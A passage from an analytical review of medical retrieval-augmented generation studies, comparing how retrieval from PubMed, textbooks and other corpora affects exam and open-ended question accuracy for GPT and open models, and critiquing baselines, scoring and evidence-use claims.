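The published average gives each question set equal weight, so the two research sets make up 40% of the score but contain 15% of the questions. If every question counts equally, GPT-3.5's gain from retrieval halves to 5.5 points and GPT-4's almost disappears. GPT-4 scored lower with retrieval on all three exams, and every model except GPT-3.5 scored lower with it on MedQA.

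PubMedQA comes close to testing models with the correct evidence supplied, because its questions derive from PubMed abstracts and the search ranked the right abstract first 79.6% of the time. The scores without documents also look too low. PMC-LLaMA scored 55.8% on PubMedQA without documents, 16 points above GPT-4, although GPT-4 beat it by 40 points on MedQA. GPT-4 may have answered "maybe" whenever it didn't know the study, which is sensible but usually counts as wrong. If so, part of its 31-point gain with retrieval came from answering "maybe" less often.

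### Five open models and four corpora

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains extend to open models that a hospital could run itself. They used five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, ten datasets, four retrieval methods and four corpora. Two of the corpora, PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, are for experts. The other two are Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. Each model received the top five documents from a single search.

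On the seven sets of open-ended questions, the best corpus raised the average word-overlap score by at most 1.2 points, from 13.1 to 14.2 for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed abstracts. About 70% of that gain came from BioASQ, whose answers are in the research literature. Its score rose from 21.7 to 27.4, though on only 80 questions. Most of the other sets contain everyday health questions, some with a single doctor's online reply as the reference answer, so a word-overlap score could easily miss an improvement.

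On the three exam sets, retrieval lowered average accuracy in 18 of 20 cases:

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

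Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of retriever or corpus. This holds for the exams, where the models' scores without retrieval differ by up to 10.7 points. On the open-ended questions, those scores differ by only 1.3 points, about as much as retrieval adds for Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the exam scores are hard to explain. Llama-3.1-70B got 91.7% of the MedQA questions right with documents from Yahoo Answers, but only 81.1% with medical textbooks. Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be that much more useful than textbooks for a medical licensing exam, so the gap more likely comes from the setup, such as how the scoring program processed the replies, which were limited to 300 tokens.

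The scores without retrieval are also unusually high. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA, but *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports only 64.7% for the same model with chain-of-thought. Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.9%, compared with 55.6% in a third study, *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026). These gaps of 19 and 26 points are much larger than nearly every effect of retrieval on exam questions. A gain or loss from retrieval is therefore meaningful only within one study, and only if that study's baseline is sound.

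### Could the models use the evidence?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use the evidence they retrieve. The main results can't establish this, because the study doesn't report how often the five retrieved documents contained the answer to an exam question. The models may have missed some questions because the documents lacked the answer.

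A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. The researchers took 100 PubMedQA questions for which, according to a judge model, all four retrieval methods had found enough information to answer. They then added 20 unrelated documents to the same evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with BM25, the word-matching retriever:

| Model | No documents | Sufficient evidence | With 20 unrelated documents added |
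|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The two Llama models clearly used the evidence, but the two Qwen models showed no sign of using it. This may not be a general weakness of Qwen2.5-72B, since Li and Zhu found that retrieval raised its PubMedQA score from 30.9% to 69.2%. Li and Zhu had the model reason step by step and then revise its answer, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues asked only for an answer.

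The last column is also odd because all five models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing. If they had only failed to find the evidence among the unrelated documents, they should have scored about 40%, as they did without documents. The extra text may have pushed them toward one wrong label or made their answers unreadable to the scoring program.

The experiment shows that irrelevant text can cancel the benefit of good evidence, at least with this prompt. It doesn't show that models in general can't use evidence, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure evidence use directly.

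### What experts found in the passages

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without 16 passages retrieved by a typical search. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgments, which included checking the retrieved passages.

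The experts worked from "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate answer has to include. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partially. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements, but only 27.8% for the exam-style questions. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

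This low coverage weakens the argument that models are bad at using evidence. If 16 passages contain barely a quarter of the information needed to answer an exam question, five probably contain even less.

The models also made poor use of the passages the search found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant ones and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%, and more than half of the passages each model cited were irrelevant.

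Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors from 68.0% to 62.0%, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%, a net loss of 2. GPT-4o's loss would be statistically significant only if 37 or fewer answers in total had changed, counting both directions. The experts also agreed only moderately about factuality. The evidence that the search worked poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that retrieval harmed factuality.

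The results for completeness show more clearly when retrieval helps. The table gives the share of must-have statements that the answers covered, with half credit for partial coverage:

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
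| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

The comparison between the first two rows is partly circular, since a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage about it. The last row avoids this problem because it depends only on the search. When the search missed a fact, Llama often left it out, even if it had included it when answering without retrieval. The model seems to have used the passages as a guide to what its answer should cover.

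### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. In the first, the model reasons its way to an answer from memory, and the system searches with that reasoning and answer instead of the question. In the second, a small model trained on the experts' judgments filters the top 256 passages, discarding those it classifies as irrelevant.

They tested both repairs together on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 clinical cases from the JAMA journals. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same model without retrieval:

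| Model | Benchmarks: ordinary retrieval | Benchmarks: repaired | JAMA cases: ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

All nine models tested on the benchmarks did better with the repairs than with ordinary retrieval. But the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better than they did without documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical sources contain, so relevant passages add little, while irrelevant ones can mislead them.

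The filter may also help by rejecting every passage for some questions, so that the model answers without documents. That would limit the harm from retrieval to a model like GPT-5.4 without making the evidence any more useful. The repaired system also answers every question twice, so a fairer baseline would let the model answer and then revise its answer, both times from memory.

Searching with the model's own reasoning can reinforce a mistake. In one pediatric case, the model's initial hypothesis was parvovirus B19, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and missed the real diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. Even after the repairs, 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited in a sample of JAMA cases were irrelevant.

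### Diagnosing the retriever and the generator

Few teams can afford 80,000 expert judgments. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, propose an automatic diagnosis. A program checks whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer, and a judge model scores how closely the reply follows that text. This sorts the replies into four groups. On 59 questions about US guidelines for preventive care, Llama-3.1-8B's replies fell into them as follows:

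| | Reply follows the text | Reply doesn't follow the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Search found the answer** | "Effective use": 29 | "Information blindness": 5 |
| **Search missed the answer** | "Lucky guess": 20 | "Correct rejection": 5 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last one is the remainder. The search missed the answer to 25 questions, while the model failed to use a retrieved answer 5 times, so improving the search is the obvious priority for this system.

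The labels are less reliable than they seem. "Effective use" and "lucky guess" are supposed to be successes and together cover 49 replies, but only about 42 replies were correct, so at least seven of the 49 must be wrong. This happens because the groups depend on whether replies follow the text rather than whether they are correct. Sorting the replies by whether the search found the answer and whether the reply was correct would fix this. The search found the answer only 34 times, so at least eight correct replies had no support in the retrieved text.

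Li and Zhu take a different approach and change one component at a time. These are GPT-3.5's scores on two of their 13 datasets:

| Setup | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, reasoning with revision | 36.7 | 61.5 |
| Retrieval, direct answer | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Retrieval, chain-of-thought | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Retrieval, reasoning with revision | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, searching only general text | 57.4 | 63.6 |
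| The same, searching with BM25 | 61.3 | 62.1 |

On PubMedQA, retrieved documents help far more than chain-of-thought. Direct answers with documents beat chain-of-thought without them by 26 points, and using both adds another 4. On MedQA, both effects are only 2 or 3 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Swapping components shows which choice matters most, but without a test that gives the model the gold evidence, it can't show whether the remaining errors come from retrieval or from the model.

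The MRAG scores for two older medical models, MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, are best ignored. Of their 20 scores on the datasets that MRAG shares with MIRAGE, 15 match MIRAGE's 2024 results to within 0.1 points despite a different retriever, corpus and prompt, so they were probably copied. Their PubMedQA scores without retrieval are exactly 10 and 20 points lower than in MIRAGE, which makes retrieval look more helpful.

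These mixed results can be reconciled with the more positive summaries of the field. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of success by 1.35. For a model that is right 60% of the time, that would mean

odds = 0.60/0.40 × 1.35 = 2.03, or about 67% correct

If accuracy started at 90%, the same ratio would raise it only to about 92%. Studies of retrieval also often use a source chosen to contain the answers, as the guideline test does. An average over such studies is weak evidence of how much retrieval helps when a model has to search a general corpus to answer an exam question.

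### Searching more than once

Some exam questions need a chain of searches, for example to identify a disease from its symptoms and then find the treatment. The second 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues introduced i-MedRAG for such questions:

1. The model reads the question and writes several search queries.
2. For each query, an ordinary retrieval system finds passages and the model writes a short answer.
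3. The model reads these queries and answers, then writes new queries.
4. After a set number of rounds, it answers the original question.

The model passes on only its short answers, which keeps the prompt small, but a wrong answer carries over without its source.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | One search (MedRAG) | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 66.5 | 73.6 |

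These are accuracies on MedQA. (The paper's text gives 75.0 for Llama with i-MedRAG, but its table has 73.6.) With Llama, i-MedRAG's 7-point lead over a single search is too large to be chance. But three rounds of three queries would take 13 model calls instead of one, and the comparison includes no method that uses a similar number. In earlier results listed in the paper, voting over several chains of thought raised GPT-3.5's MedQA accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3% without any documents. As in the chemistry experiments, some of i-MedRAG's gain may therefore come from extra reasoning instead of extra evidence.

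MedHopQA, a 2025 competition, tests multi-hop questions more directly. *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1* (2025) describes the competition's 1,000 questions about diseases, genes and chemicals, each of which requires information from more than one document. The questions emphasize rare diseases, which makes the test more informative because a model is less likely to know the answers already.

*UETQuintet at BioCreative IX* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that split a question into a chain of smaller ones only if it needed several steps, and answered simpler questions directly to save time. The system retrieved text from several sources and used worked examples. It matched the reference answer exactly on 84% of questions, which put it second on the leaderboard. That score doesn't show how much the splitting, the sources or the examples contributed. The CaresAI team trained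 a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They report that their system's answers could be long-winded and inconsistently formatted, which exact matching penalizes.

Newer medical systems are closer to ReAct because their agents decide what to search for next. Kim and colleagues cite examples from 2026, including the multi-agent system SEMA-RAG, but tested only single searches. None of the medical studies described here compares such an agent with a single search and chain-of-thought on the same questions and budget. The closest evidence is Saqlain's small test on SciFact, where ReAct-style search had no clear advantage in accuracy.

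### When retrieval helps

**The corpus has to contain the answer.** With PubMed abstracts, GPT-3.5 got 88.5% of the BioASQ questions in MIRAGE right. With StatPearls it got only 59.7%, below the 74.3% it scored without documents. StatPearls is a good medical source, but it rarely reports the research findings that the BioASQ questions are about.

**Retrieval also needs to supply something the model doesn't know.** In the guideline test by Sivakumar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B got 35% right from memory and 71% with retrieval. A guideline's exact recommendations are hard to recall, whereas GPT-5.4 could answer most exam questions without retrieval. The information that doctors most need to look up, such as a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record, rarely appears in public benchmarks. Retrieval might help a strong model much more with that information than these results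 suggest.

Li and Zhu tested Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on PubMedQA and MedQA and found that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with model size. Larger models retain more knowledge from training, so they have less to gain from retrieved documents, but they also interpret those documents better. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the documents contain the answer.

The number of passages should suit the type of question. On PubMedQA, where one abstract is usually enough to answer the question, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did best with a single passage. On exam questions, it improved with up to 32 passages, but with eight or fewer it could do worse than with none.

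Repeated searches help most when the question involves several steps. On MedQA's patient cases, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.1 points higher with i-MedRAG's repeated searches than with a single search, but on the simpler questions of MMLU-Med it scored only 0.4 points higher.

In the expert evaluation, 94.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's statements were factual when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. This is only a correlation, since easier facts may also be easier to find. Still, the difference gives users a reason to open the cited source.
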